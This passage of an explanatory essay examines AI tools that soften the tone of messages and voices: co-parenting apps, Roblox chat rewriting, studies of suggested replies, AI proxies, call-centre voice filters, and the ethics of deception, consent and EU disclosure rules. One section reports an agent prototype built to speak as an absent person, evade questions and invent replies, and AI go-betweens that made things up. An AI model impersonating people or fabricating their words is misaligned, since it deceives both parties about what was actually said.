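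A parent with a high, hesitant voice and a seriously ill child might have a good reason to use the same filter. If doctors underestimate such callers, a deeper voice could get the child the right ambulance. The experiment cannot show whether doctors underestimate them, because the child in it was not seriously ill. Even if the filter helped that parent, it would not help callers who lacked it, and its advantage would shrink as more people used it. Training doctors to discount the caller's voice, if that is possible, would help all callers.

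## Rewriting the tone of written messages between people

A writer can check a change of tone before anyone else sees it, but a caller using a voice filter can't, because the listener hears the altered version within a fraction of a second. A program can also store the original message with the new one so that the reader can compare them later. But softening a text means rewording it, which makes it harder to preserve its meaning.

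### Four designs

Several of these products are for separated parents, who have to keep messaging each other about their children even if they get on badly. One of the oldest is OurFamilyWizard, an app that keeps a permanent record of messages, which neither parent can edit or delete. Its original tone tool warned writers before they sent a message. According to OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter™ for Messaging*, the tool flags language in a draft that could seem upsetting, humiliating or aggressive, and the writer decides what to do about it.

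The app now also suggests rewrites. According to OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant*, the writer picks one of five tones, such as "considerate" or "direct", and can use, edit or ignore the result. The other parent doesn't see the draft. AppClose, a rival app, combines warnings with rewrites. According to its *How do I use Co-Parent Assist while messaging*, a parent warned about a harmful-looking message can send it anyway, edit it or ask for a safer version. According to Coram (2025), the British government has funded a similar tool from the relationship charity Relate that suggests clearer and more empathetic wording.

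Familiar email tools also leave the decision to the writer. Aoyama and colleagues cite Grammarly, which makes small changes to a text, and Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests replies.

In March 2026, the gaming platform Roblox began using AI to automatically reword forbidden language in chat messages before delivering them. It had previously replaced such language with hash marks, so a player who swore while warning a friend about a monster might have sent only "###########". In an example from Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!" The writer can't refuse the change, but everyone in the chat is told that the text has been rephrased, and swearing still breaks the rules. Roblox would never have delivered the original, so the rewrite preserves more of the player's meaning than hash marks did. The company admits that the rephrasing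 won't always be perfect but gives no error rate in its announcement.

An app can also restrict what people write. Peaceful CoParent can force parents to choose from pre-written messages and set a waiting period between messages.

A **filter chosen by the reader** changes incoming messages. Sol Kennedy, founder of the co-parenting app BestInterest, got the idea during his divorce, when he hired a former co-worker to act as a "customer service agent" between him and his former partner. In Karen Covy's podcast episode *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace*, he explains that the app rewrites messages in a "mediator voice". If he reminded the other parent to collect the children at 3 p.m. "because you are always late", the app would show only that Sol would like them to collect the children at 3 p.m. The reader can open the original at any time and can choose to get notifications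 only once a day, except for messages the app flags as urgent.

BestInterest advertises that the other parent doesn't have to use the app or agree to it. According to the episode's notes, they don't have to know about it either. The writer may therefore not know that the app is altering their messages, but the reader chose the filter and can see the original message.

### One hostile message in four versions

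Suppose that Alex writes to Sam, the other parent of their children:

"You're late with the damn school money AGAIN. Send the $200 by Friday or you won't see the kids this weekend. You're useless."

The table shows what Sam might receive under each design. The versions are illustrations, not output from the products.

| Design | What Sam might read | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "You're late with the school money again. Send the $200 by Friday or you won't see the kids this weekend." | Alex has removed the swearing and the insult but kept the threat. Alex could also have ignored the warning. |
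| Suggested rewrite, accepted | "Sorry to chase you about this. Could you send the $200 for school by Friday, so it's sorted before the weekend?" | The accusation, threat and insult are gone. The deadline is now a request, and there is an apology Alex never made. |
| Automatic rewrite of swearing only | "You're late with the school money AGAIN. Send the $200 by Friday or you won't see the kids this weekend. You're useless." | Only "damn" is gone. |
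| Reader's filter | "Alex would like you to send $200 for school by Friday." | The amount and deadline remain. The accusation, threat and insult are gone unless Sam opens the original. |

The apology is a minor problem if Alex reads the suggestion, because Alex can delete the apology before sending the message. If a system automatically rewrote whole messages this way, Alex could apologise without knowing it, and a court might later read the message.

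The threat matters more. If Alex accepts the suggested rewrite, Alex at least has a chance to notice that it omits the threat. If Sam's filter removes the threat instead, Alex assumes that Sam has read it. Sam may then miss the deadline, arrive on Saturday to collect the children, and find that Alex won't hand them over. A filter meant to keep information about the children should pass on a threat to withhold them. BestInterest might do so, since Kennedy told Karen Covy that it checks messages against the parents' agreed schedule and points out possible violations.

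The designs also leave different evidence. With a suggested rewrite, the permanent record contains the polite message Alex sent but not the first draft. Kennedy confirms that BestInterest doesn't save a draft that a parent rewrites before sending either, but it saves the original of every incoming message, which the reader can take to court. *Post-Separation Parenting App Information*, a guide from the Australian National University, notes that separated parents, including those who fear the other parent, often value apps for collecting evidence. A suggested rewrite may spare Sam some abuse, but it can also make Alex look calmer to a judge than Alex is.

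### Keeping the meaning

OurFamilyWizard promises that its Writing Assistant doesn't change the writer's meaning or delete important details. Research on AI editing suggests that this is difficult. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. The models changed the meaning more than the students did in their own revisions, and significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the comparison.

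The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged them to change the content. They were fairly small, newer models outperform them, and an essay has more room for error than a short message. But an error in a short message can do more damage, for instance if the rewrite drops a "not" from a text about who is collecting the children.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites research in which such light edits made writing more formal and impersonal and sharply reduced use of the first person. That would be a poor result for a parent who wrote "I can't cover this on my own", because a polite rewrite such as "Prompt payment would be appreciated" leaves out the reason for asking.

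It is also hard to tell which messages need softening. *Words Like Knives* (2025) argues that there may be no single standard for what counts as conflict, and that software should take the history of the relationship into account. "Have fun with your friends" is harmless between most couples, but could be cruel after an affair. Kennedy acknowledges that some messages contain hidden triggers that software may not detect. BestInterest partly avoids the problem by keeping what concerns the children instead of looking only for insults, but it still has to identify what concerns them. "I've lost my job" doesn't mention the children, yet it may explain why the school money is late.

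### Early experiments on suggested messages

Three experiments, published in two papers in 2023, tested how AI suggestions affect conversations. All of them used older technology than today's rewriting tools.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue by text. The researchers randomly decided whether each person could use Google's suggested replies, which made up 14.3% of the messages sent. This let them estimate the effect of using the suggestions. The more suggestions a person used, the more cooperative their partner found them and the closer the partner felt to them.

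By contrast, people who thought their partner was using suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative and more dominant, and felt less close to them. Their guesses were only slightly accurate, with a correlation of 0.22 between suspected and actual use. Suspicion was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the low ratings. People who already found their partner cold may have suspected them of using suggested replies for that reason.

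A more recent review, *Human 2.0?*, suggests that people object less to AI itself than to the impression that the writer has outsourced personal effort. If so, an apology that seems written by software may be less welcome than a clumsy one the writer clearly worked on.

In a second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues gave 291 pairs of participants positive suggestions, negative suggestions, Google's ordinary suggestions or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive ones or Google's, but conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none. Because the results depended on the wording of the suggestions, whoever writes them or trains the system that produces them has some influence over the tone of other people's conversations.

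Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, studied AI rewrites of people's messages. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people and paired those who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 regularly offered one person three new versions of a message before it was sent. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit any of these, or keep the original. The suggestions appeared whether or not the message was hostile.

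Writers accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions, which mainly benefited their partners. When a writer had received at least one suggestion, the partner rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted pairs did, and scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents. In full-length conversations with four suggestions, partners scored about 6 points higher on willingness to respect opponents. Writers also became more willing to respect opponents, but they did not find the conversation any better. The suggestions had no detectable effect on anyone's views about guns, and the benefits had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again nearly three months later.

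Argyle and colleagues also checked that the rewrites changed the tone without changing the topic. This is a fairly weak test of whether the content stayed the same. Their example of an acknowledgement, "I can see you care a lot about this issue", fits a conversation about guns but expresses a respect that the writer may not feel.

### Warnings compared with rewrites

A warning leaves every word to the writer, so it can't distort the message, but it may not do enough. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning alone with suggested rewrites in real couples' disagreements. The main analysis covered 31 people. Each couple had four 16-minute text discussions about topics they found moderately upsetting, using a different version of the software each time. The software held back any message that seemed verbally aggressive until the writer changed it or chose to send it anyway.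 After each discussion, participants rated how well they had communicated on a seven-point scale.

| Version | What the writer saw | Median rating | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing | 5.00 | – |
| Warning | "Verbal aggression detected" | 5.29 | No significant difference |
| Neutral guide | A suggested rewrite in a detached tone | 5.71 | Higher (p = 0.012) |
| Empathetic guide | A suggested rewrite in a friendly tone, with points for revising | 5.71 | Higher (p = 0.002) |

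The warning may still have helped a little, since a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. Only the empathetic guide did significantly better than the warning. Both guides could also analyse the two partners' feelings and needs on request, so the suggested wording may not explain all of the improvement. Participants gave the ratings themselves and could see which version they were using.

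Seven of the couples, too few for a statistical test, then used the software for real arguments over four weeks. Several people said the empathetic guide's long messages were easy to ignore when they were angry, and one of them preferred the neutral guide because it was brief. Another participant worried that detailed suggestions would make people lose their own words and personality. The guidance that helps most in a calm discussion may therefore be too much for people who are furious.

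Evidence from much larger products is weaker. Roblox found that notifications and time-outs together reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%. The notifications told players that they had already broken a rule, and the time-outs may have caused much of the reduction. OurFamilyWizard (2025) reported that its rewriting tool handled more than 10,000 messages in testing and that 90% of testers found the suggestions helpful, but those testers were the people writing the messages. A better test would measure whether the parents who received the messages felt less attacked and whether the two parents argued less.

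### Who keeps talking to whom

Better conversations could also change whom people choose to talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) tested this with strangers discussing divisive political topics. Participants chatted in small groups for four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each round. Some had no help, while others received AI-written messages that they could send, edit or ignore. For some of those receiving messages, the AI argued firmly for their position, while for others it also considered the rest of the group's opinions and looked for common ground.

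The researchers measured how strongly people grouped themselves with others who agreed with them, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the common-ground suggestions, this measure fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, a significantly different trend from the groups without help. Suggestions that argued only for the user's side did not significantly change it, although opinions in different groups moved further apart than without help. People did not switch groups more often with AI. The common-ground suggestions made conversations more positive, and groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more mixed.

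In May 2026, Huq and colleagues ran a supplementary experiment, later added to the paper, in which participants saw only an instruction to acknowledge others' points and seek common ground. The instruction had no detectable effect on segregation. This suggests people need help with wording as well as good advice, but the comparison is imperfect because this experiment took place months after the main one. The two experiments included 711 people in total, and neither followed them beyond a session of about half an hour.

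When participants used a suggestion, they sent it unchanged 96.3% of the time, which casts doubt on relying on writers to check what AI proposes. They may have read and approved each one, but they had only three minutes per round, and a new suggestion appeared whenever someone posted. A parent answering a hostile message late at night may not check much more carefully than they did.

### Agents and proxies that speak for someone

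In the chat system from Aoyama and colleagues, each person talks only to an agent standing in for the other, which removes this check. The prototype's instructions show how much an agent might invent. It must write as if it were the absent person and be evasive when it doesn't know the answer to a question. In one illustration, Alice mentions that she went hiking, and the agent standing in for Bob immediately replies, "That sounds refreshing!", before Bob has heard about the hike. The prototype also delays its messages to imitate a human pace.

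If Alex and Sam used such a system, the agent might leave out the threat about the weekend. Sam could then ask what would happen if the money came late and get a vague answer that Alex never gave. Aoyama and colleagues have not reported tests with users, but *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) evaluated related AI go-betweens that collect information from a sender and answer the recipient's questions. These go-betweens captured the information with varying accuracy, organised the same input inconsistently, and tended to make things up.

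A proxy can also help people who would otherwise stay silent. Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, built one for groups meeting in the same room. Each person wears a headset with a private menu. Someone who disagrees with the group can choose to challenge a point, then select and confirm one of three possible objections. A virtual character called Bob, whom everyone can see at the table, then raises his hand and makes the objection aloud without saying who chose it.

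In a test with 16 people, half said they had used Bob to make a point they did not make aloud themselves, while three (18.8%) said they had used an anonymous text board this way. The researchers saw Bob's remarks lead to a longer exchange among several people three times, but never saw this happen after a post on the board. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a group is more likely to discuss an objection it hears than one it has to notice on a screen.

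Bob's users confirm an objection before the software rephrases it, so they don't get to approve the final wording. Some participants doubted whether they could trust the rephrasing and whether the remark was still theirs. Showing them the exact sentence first would help, but it would take time, and participants already had concerns about Bob's timing.

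## Who is deceived, and about what

When SoftVoice softens a shouting caller's voice, the words stay the same and nobody says anything false. Yet the worker may think the caller was calm, and the caller may think the worker heard the shouting. Whether this counts as deception depends on how deception is defined and on what the worker and the caller each believe.

### Lying, deceiving, withholding and manipulating

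Lying is the narrowest of these ideas. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to someone that one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. A fake smile is not a lie because it is not a statement. According to Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, every reasonable definition of lying requires an insincere statement. So a voice filter that leaves the words unchanged can't turn an honest call into a lie, but a company using one would be lying if it told callers it never altered their voices.

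Deceiving is broader than lying. On the traditional definition, it means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, and it doesn't require a statement. Mahon's examples are packing a bag as though leaving on holiday, to catch a thief, and saying something true in a faked accent. Deceiving has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Many philosophers say that someone who causes a false belief by accident has only misled the other person, not deceived them.

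Withholding means keeping someone from learning something without giving them a false belief, such as by hiding part of the newspaper. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count this as a kind of deception, but Mahon suggests it only keeps the other person ignorant.

A tone filter can withhold a speaker's mood or deceive listeners about it, depending on how natural it sounds. The monotone voice in the KAIST study was robotic, so listeners could tell little about the caller's mood but had no particular reason to think he was calm. A natural-sounding calm voice would lead them to think he was. *The onion test for integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends hiding things without misleading people about them. For example, someone might mention that they generally keep their health private, so that others don't take their silence as a sign of good health.

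Philosophers agree less about what manipulation is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle describes accounts that treat it as hidden influence, as trickery or as pressure. An unnoticed artificial smile that helps to sell a television package is a clear case of hidden influence. The pressure account applies more naturally to the customer, since someone who shouts until they get a refund they aren't owed is manipulating the worker. A filter may make that harder.

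People can be tricked into emotions as well as beliefs. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. An added smile could therefore manipulate a customer who believes nothing false, by making them feel warmer towards a contract than its terms deserve. Softening an angry voice could instead make an emotion suit the situation better, if a worker is more frightened of a distant caller than the danger justifies.

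Software can try out different voices and keep whichever sells most without anyone intending to trick customers. But the philosopher Michael Klenk, in a proposal that Noggle discusses, defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the influencer wants. A company that adjusted its workers' voices to maximise sales, and ignored whether customers were making better decisions, would fit that definition.

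### How a sound can mislead

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Spots mean measles only if the patient actually has measles, which Grice called natural meaning. Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. This second kind of meaning depends on someone intending to produce a belief in other people, partly by getting them to recognise that intention.

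A person can cause a false belief without communicating in this sense. Grice imagines leaving someone's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. Leaving it there doesn't tell the detective that the owner is guilty, and the plan would fail if the detective realised why it was there.

A caller's voice may rise and shake involuntarily, which is a natural sign of anger, or the caller may raise it on purpose to communicate to the worker that the problem is serious. Wharton (2009), in *Prosody and gesture*, places angry and friendly tones at the natural end of a range that runs to properly linguistic features such as the stress within a word. But Wharton also points out, in *Pragmatics and Non-Verbal Communication*, that an aggressive tone can affect how much anger listeners think a speaker means to convey.

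Softening a caller's involuntary angry tone replaces evidence of anger with false evidence of calm. If the caller was shouting deliberately, softening also removes part of the message, such as "I'm serious about this."

Tone may mislead people more easily than words. Grice notes that a photograph of a man being too familiar with a woman would make her husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, while a drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he thought the artist meant to inform him. A voice works more like the photograph. Wharton argues that recognising intentions probably plays a limited role in recognising emotions, so a listener who hears a calm voice may never ask whether someone meant it to sound calm.

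### The possible false beliefs

A caller who shouts and gets a cheerful reply will probably assume that the worker heard the anger and stayed cheerful. But if software softened the caller's voice, the worker may not have heard the anger. The caller may then wrongly conclude that the worker doesn't care.

Callers already assume, as people do on any call, that workers can hear them shouting, and the company made that assumption false. If this is deception, it best fits what Chisholm and Feehan call deception by omission, which includes intentionally letting someone go on believing something untrue. Mahon's example is not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus. On definitions that require the deceiver to cause or maintain the belief, the company has only failed to correct a mistake.

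The worker may wrongly believe that the caller is calm. One test of whether a company intends this is whether the filter would still work if the worker knew about it. SoftVoice probably would, because a quieter, gentler sound should be easier to listen to even for someone who knows the caller is furious. The false belief is then a side effect, and the company can prevent it by telling its workers.

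The effect of an added smile, like those in the speed-dating experiment, may depend more on secrecy, because people who knew that software had added the friendliness would probably give it less weight. But a worker who wants to help may sound bored at the end of a long shift, and a little added warmth would then give the customer a truer impression.

Listeners can also form false beliefs about something other than the speaker. For example, emergency doctors who heard a deeper voice judged the child's condition more urgent.

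The same test applies when accent conversion leaves a customer believing that a worker in Manila is local. Software meant to make speech clearer should work just as well if the customer knows where the worker is, but software meant to avoid prejudice works better if the customer doesn't know.

Finally, either person may believe that neither voice is being altered. This belief supports the others, because someone who knew about the filter would be more cautious about what they inferred from the voice. People may also be too confident that they would notice an alteration. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability. That research was on video, but in most of the voice experiments, too, few people noticed the changes.

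### How much a calm voice reveals

An invented example shows the difference between misleading a worker and leaving them with less information. Suppose 30% of a company's callers are furious. Furious callers sound harsh 80% of the time, while other callers sound harsh 10% of the time, perhaps because they are in a hurry. The company installs a filter that softens three-quarters of harsh voices, whether or not the caller is furious. The table shows the results for 2,000 callers.

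| What the worker hears | Furious callers | Other callers | Share who are furious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh voice, no filter | 480 | 140 | 77% |
| Calm voice, no filter | 120 | 1,260 | 8.7% |
| Harsh voice, with filter | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| Calm voice, with filter | 480 | 1,365 | 26% |

Without the filter, 120 of the 1,380 callers who sound calm are furious, or 8.7%. The filter makes another 360 furious callers and 105 others sound calm, which raises the furious share to 480 of 1,845, or 26%.

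A worker who doesn't know about the filter will interpret calm voices as they did before. They will expect about 160 of the 1,845 calm-sounding callers to be furious, when 480 actually are. They may eventually notice that many callers say furious things in gentle voices, but they could easily draw the wrong conclusion, such as that customers have become coldly hostile.

A worker who knows about the filter and how often it acts can use the correct figure of 26%. They aren't misled, but they have less information than before. Suppose they assume that harsh-sounding callers are furious and calm-sounding ones are not, which is the best guess they can make from tone alone. Without the filter, they misjudge 260 callers out of 2,000. With it, they misjudge 515. If they ignored tone and assumed that nobody was furious, they would misjudge 600. Compared with ignoring tone, listening to it prevents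 340 mistakes without the filter and 85 with it.

Fallis (2020) argues similarly in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. In the call-centre example, hearing a calm voice lowers the probability that the caller is furious from 30% to 8.7% without the filter, but only to 26% with it.

*Real Fakes* argues that fakes can interfere with knowledge without interfering with true belief. A worker who believes a calm-sounding caller is calm will usually still be right, but the voice is weaker evidence than it used to be.

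If the worker's screen marked every softened call, the worker would have all the information that a harsh voice used to provide, without having to hear the harshness. Of the 465 marked callers, 360 (77%) would be furious, the same share as among harsh voices without the filter. A caller with an unmarked calm voice would again have an 8.7% probability of being furious.

### The argument that covert alteration wrongs both people

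*Deepfakes and Democracy* argues that a fake video in an election could harm both the candidate it shows and the voters who believe it. Covert alteration of a call can also affect two people at once. The argument against it has five premises:

1. People rely on tone to judge how others feel and to show how they feel themselves.
2. This is reasonable when they have no sign that anyone has altered the sound.
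3. Covert alteration gives the listener a false belief about the speaker's feelings, and gives the speaker a false belief about what the listener heard.
4. The company that installed the software knows this and could correct both beliefs by telling people.
5. Knowingly leaving people with false beliefs that they reasonably rely on wrongs them, unless there is a good enough reason for it.

It follows that covert alteration wrongs both people unless the company has a good enough reason.

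The claims about reliance are hard to dispute, since even doctors handling emergency calls seem to rely on tone. The claim that both people end up with false beliefs is weaker, because it holds only when neither knows about the software. If a company tells its workers about SoftVoice but doesn't tell callers, only the callers have a complaint. With accent conversion, the customer is usually the one who doesn't know. The argument should therefore conclude that covert alteration wrongs whoever relies on a false belief, which may be one person or both.

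Telling no lies doesn't make a company's omissions harmless, even if lying is worse. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) describes a long dispute between philosophers who think lying is wrong in a distinctive way and those who think deliberately omitting relevant truths is just as bad.

Callers don't seem to have a right to make workers feel their anger, so softening their tone doesn't in itself wrong them. If a company had a manager read each complaint aloud in a pleasant voice, customers could hardly say that this wronged them. But customers who knew about the arrangement would also know that shouting was pointless, and could put their anger into words instead. Callers who don't know about the filter lose that chance, so keeping it secret wrongs them.

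Noggle distinguishes two views of when manipulation can be justified. On the first, it is always wrong to some extent, though other considerations can outweigh this. On the second, it is only presumed wrong and is sometimes not wrong at all, as with trickery in games. On either view, protecting workers from abuse is a strong reason to soften callers' voices. It is a much weaker reason to hide the filter from workers, who would probably still benefit if they knew about it. The case for hiding it from callers is stronger, because some might shout louder or insult the worker more if they knew, but that is a guess that a company could test.

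### Comparisons with ordinary self-presentation

Defenders of these tools can point out that people have always managed how they seem to others. Call centres have long trained workers to sound cheerful whatever their mood, and few customers call this deception, partly because most understand that the cheerfulness is part of the job. A contributor to AskPhilosophers makes a similar point about answering "Fine, thanks" on the phone despite having a headache, arguing that this mostly doesn't sacrifice the truth because people recognise the greeting as a pattern.

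This comparison is a good defence of adding a slight smile to a worker's voice, if customers don't read more into it than they would into a trained voice. But an exhausted or frightened worker may fail to keep up a trained voice, so it still reveals something. The comparison also doesn't cover softening an angry customer's voice, because the customer hasn't tried to sound calm and may want the worker to know they're angry.

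Make-up changes how someone looks without any announcement, and people dress up for interviews to make a good impression. Noggle points out that wearing good clothes once is little evidence of what someone is usually like, yet it would be odd to call dressing up manipulative. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work Noggle discusses, uses the word more broadly, counting it as manipulation to soothe a person's insecurities to make a conversation easier. Cohen concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad.

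These examples help justify choosing a filter for oneself, especially where others expect one to make an effort. Make-up would be more like SoftVoice if a company applied it to people's faces without telling them. Make-up also usually stays the same while the wearer's mood changes, so a friend can still see them frown, whereas a tone filter changes the vocal cues to mood.

Telephone compression is a harder comparison, because phone calls have never reproduced voices exactly. The equipment removes high frequencies, and many systems even out loudness, which makes shouting less obvious. If these changes are acceptable without a warning, it may seem inconsistent to object to a filter that alters the voice a little more.

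Removing high frequencies affects calm and angry voices alike, and a listener can often hear that the line is poor. An anger filter mainly affects voices that sound angry and makes them resemble calm ones, so the errors all make callers seem calmer than they are, and the line can still sound good. But the difference is partly one of degree. A limit on sudden loud noises also hides some anger, for a reason unrelated to emotion, and it would be excessive to say this wrongs the caller if the anger is still clear from the rest of the voice.

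Altering a voice can make communication more accurate, as with speech aids for disabled people. Parkinson's disease can make a person's voice quiet and flat, so listeners may mistakenly think the speaker is bored or unfriendly. Software that restored some warmth would correct this mistake. Listeners might still wrongly believe that the voice was unaltered, but they would be right about how the speaker felt, which is usually what matters to the conversation. Telling every listener about the software could force the speaker to reveal a disability.

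A speech aid that makes a speaker's tone match their feelings more closely shows that covert alteration isn't always deceptive in a way that matters. This doesn't defend all filters, because softening a furious caller's voice makes the tone match the caller's feelings less.

The last reply is that nobody will be fooled once filters are common. The call-centre example partly supports this, because a worker who knows how often the filter acts has accurate expectations. Social conventions could also help. If everyone knew that a helpline softened voices, callers could say how angry they were instead of shouting. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognise how far trust in recordings depends on social norms, and that the history of manipulated photographs offers important precedents.

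Knowing only that filters are common would be less useful, because a caller still wouldn't know whether the worker on this call had heard their anger, and a worker would still have less information about each caller.

Research on animal signals helps explain why the loss of information could last. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, describe how funnel-web spiders compete for a web by making it vibrate. The vibrations reveal each spider's weight, and a clearly lighter spider retreats. A spider can't easily fake its weight, but a researcher can make a light one seem heavy by attaching a weight to its back. Similarly, a filter can make a furious caller sound calm when the caller would find that hard to do unaided.

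Atencia-Linares and Artiga are fairly optimistic about photographs and videos, because signals can stay useful even when some are fake. Insects may keep visiting flowers even if many have no pollen, as long as a wasted visit does them little harm and missing one with pollen would harm them a lot. Workers might likewise keep trusting calm voices if misjudging a furious caller did little harm, but they would have reason to stop if a mistake could be serious.

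People who sound calm because they are calm would then be doubted too. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* raises the possibility that people who learn what deepfakes can do will also trust authentic videos less. In the call-centre example, 1,260 callers are not furious and sound calm without the filter. A worker who doesn't know which voices have been softened has to treat each of these callers as 26% likely to be furious, three times the likelihood before the company installed the filter.

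## Consent and disclosure

Telling callers that software softens their voices ends the deception, but it doesn't mean they have agreed to it. Consent also requires giving them a say in whether the software is used.

### What valid consent requires

Consent to tone alteration is valid only if people have enough information, a real alternative and a way to withdraw. They need to know what the software changes, whom it serves and whether anyone keeps the original audio. They have a real alternative if they can refuse without losing what they called for. They must also be able to withdraw during the conversation, because someone may only realise halfway through a bad call that they want the other person to hear their unaltered voice. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, sets similar conditions where a company relies on consent.

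Many call centres play a message such as "this call may be recorded", which doesn't mention alteration. A better message would be "Our staff hear callers through software that makes raised voices sound calmer. Press 9 to turn it off." A caller who hears this and stays on the line without pressing 9 knows about the filter and has chosen not to refuse it. If the message didn't offer a way to turn the filter off, it would still inform callers, but staying on the line would be weak evidence of agreement, because someone with no electricity who has waited 40 minutes to speak to a person can't sensibly hang up over a filter.

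Whether a company needs the caller's consent is less clear. Workers can turn down the volume in their headsets without asking, and few callers would claim a right to stop them. But callers are less likely to guess that a tone filter is in use, and it can remove more than loudness, including the stress on the word that a complaint depends on. Callers therefore have a strong claim to know about the filter and a weaker claim to veto it, though the claim to a veto is stronger the more of their meaning the filter might remove.

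Accent conversion and added smiles change a worker's voice for hours every day. Even if an employer fully explains the software, workers who would lose their jobs by refusing it have no real alternative. Signing a consent form when hired also doesn't give them a way to withdraw later. Applicants who could easily get a similar job without the software are in a better position, but such jobs become hard to find if most call centres adopt it. Consent is more credible when workers can do the same job, at the same pay, with the software off.

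When software converts a worker's accent, it leaves the customer's own voice unaltered, so the customer mainly needs to be told about it to avoid drawing false conclusions from what they hear. A right to demand the unaltered voice would be riskier, because a hostile customer could use it to remove a worker's protection. Workers who hear softened versions of callers' voices also keep their own voices unaltered, but their employer chose the filter for them, so they need a way to refuse it as well as be told about it.

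### What 303 people found acceptable

The survey by Guerouaou and colleagues is useful evidence of what people think about secrecy, although it is easy to misread. Participants read about an imaginary device called MyVoicePlus, worn at the throat and in the ear and disguised as jewellery. They judged 12 scenarios in which a doctor or a life coach had recommended it. In one, a waiter used it to sound more cheerful and earn more tips. In another, call-centre operators used it to make angry customers less tiring to listen to. About half the participants imagined being the user, and the others imagined being the person the user talked to.

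For each scenario they answered three questions on a scale from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 9 (totally acceptable), with 5 as the midpoint.

| How acceptable is it to... | Average score |
|---|---|
| use the device openly? | 6.49 |
| hide it from conversation partners? | 6.08 |
| hide it from its own user? | 3.3 |

When everyone knew about the device, participants preferred medical uses (6.7) to uses that enhanced ordinary abilities (6.2). They were more comfortable with reducing anxiety (6.8) or anger (6.5) than with adding a smile (6.3). Scores were lower for changing what the user hears, which Guerouaou and colleagues suggest may reflect a worry about having one's real experience distorted. Scores were similar whether participants imagined being the user (6.43) or the other person (6.55).

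The researchers conclude that the only real objection is to altering a speaker's voice without their knowledge. Their article for a general audience, CNRS News's *The unforeseen acceptance of deepfakes*, likewise describes this as the one problematic case. But the question with the low score also covered listeners, because it was about hiding the device from a user who was "talking, or hearing others" with a modified voice.

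The difference matters in the call-centre scenario, where the operator is the user and the customer is the speaker whose voice changes. Hiding the filter from the customer falls under the second question, about conversation partners, which scored 6.08. That score doesn't show whether people accept or object to secretly softening a customer's voice, because it is an average over all 12 scenarios, and only four of them changed how the user heard other people. Higher scores for the other eight could easily mask a low score for those four.

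The wording may also have raised the score for secrecy. The English version of the paper refers to lying, but the French question used *cacher* (to hide), which sounds milder. The question asked about hiding the device from one's *entourage*, which usually suggests family and friends more than a company's customers. Participants also read that secrecy would make the device considerably more effective. But the idea of a doctor secretly altering someone's voice through a device on their throat may have lowered the score for hiding it from the user. Guerouaou and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently to software on a video call.

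All the participants lived in France, and their average age was 25.7. Most came from a pool of mainly university students, and 70% had at least a bachelor's degree. They judged a device that always worked and sounded natural. Aucouturier's link to Alta Voce is also relevant, because CNRS News reports that the company's research helped inspire the scenarios. A more informative survey would ask callers and call-centre workers about a filter that a company had chosen and hidden, ideally after playing them their own altered voices.

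### The EU's disclosure duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four duties to disclose the use of AI. They have applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with one of them, the duty to mark synthetic content. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *You Talkin' to Me* that the EU's Digital Omnibus package has delayed other parts of the Act but left Article 50 largely untouched.

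The Act doesn't mention tone filters, so applying it to them takes some interpretation. The table relies on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Duty | Who must act | Does it cover a live tone filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Vendor | Probably not, because the other party is a person |
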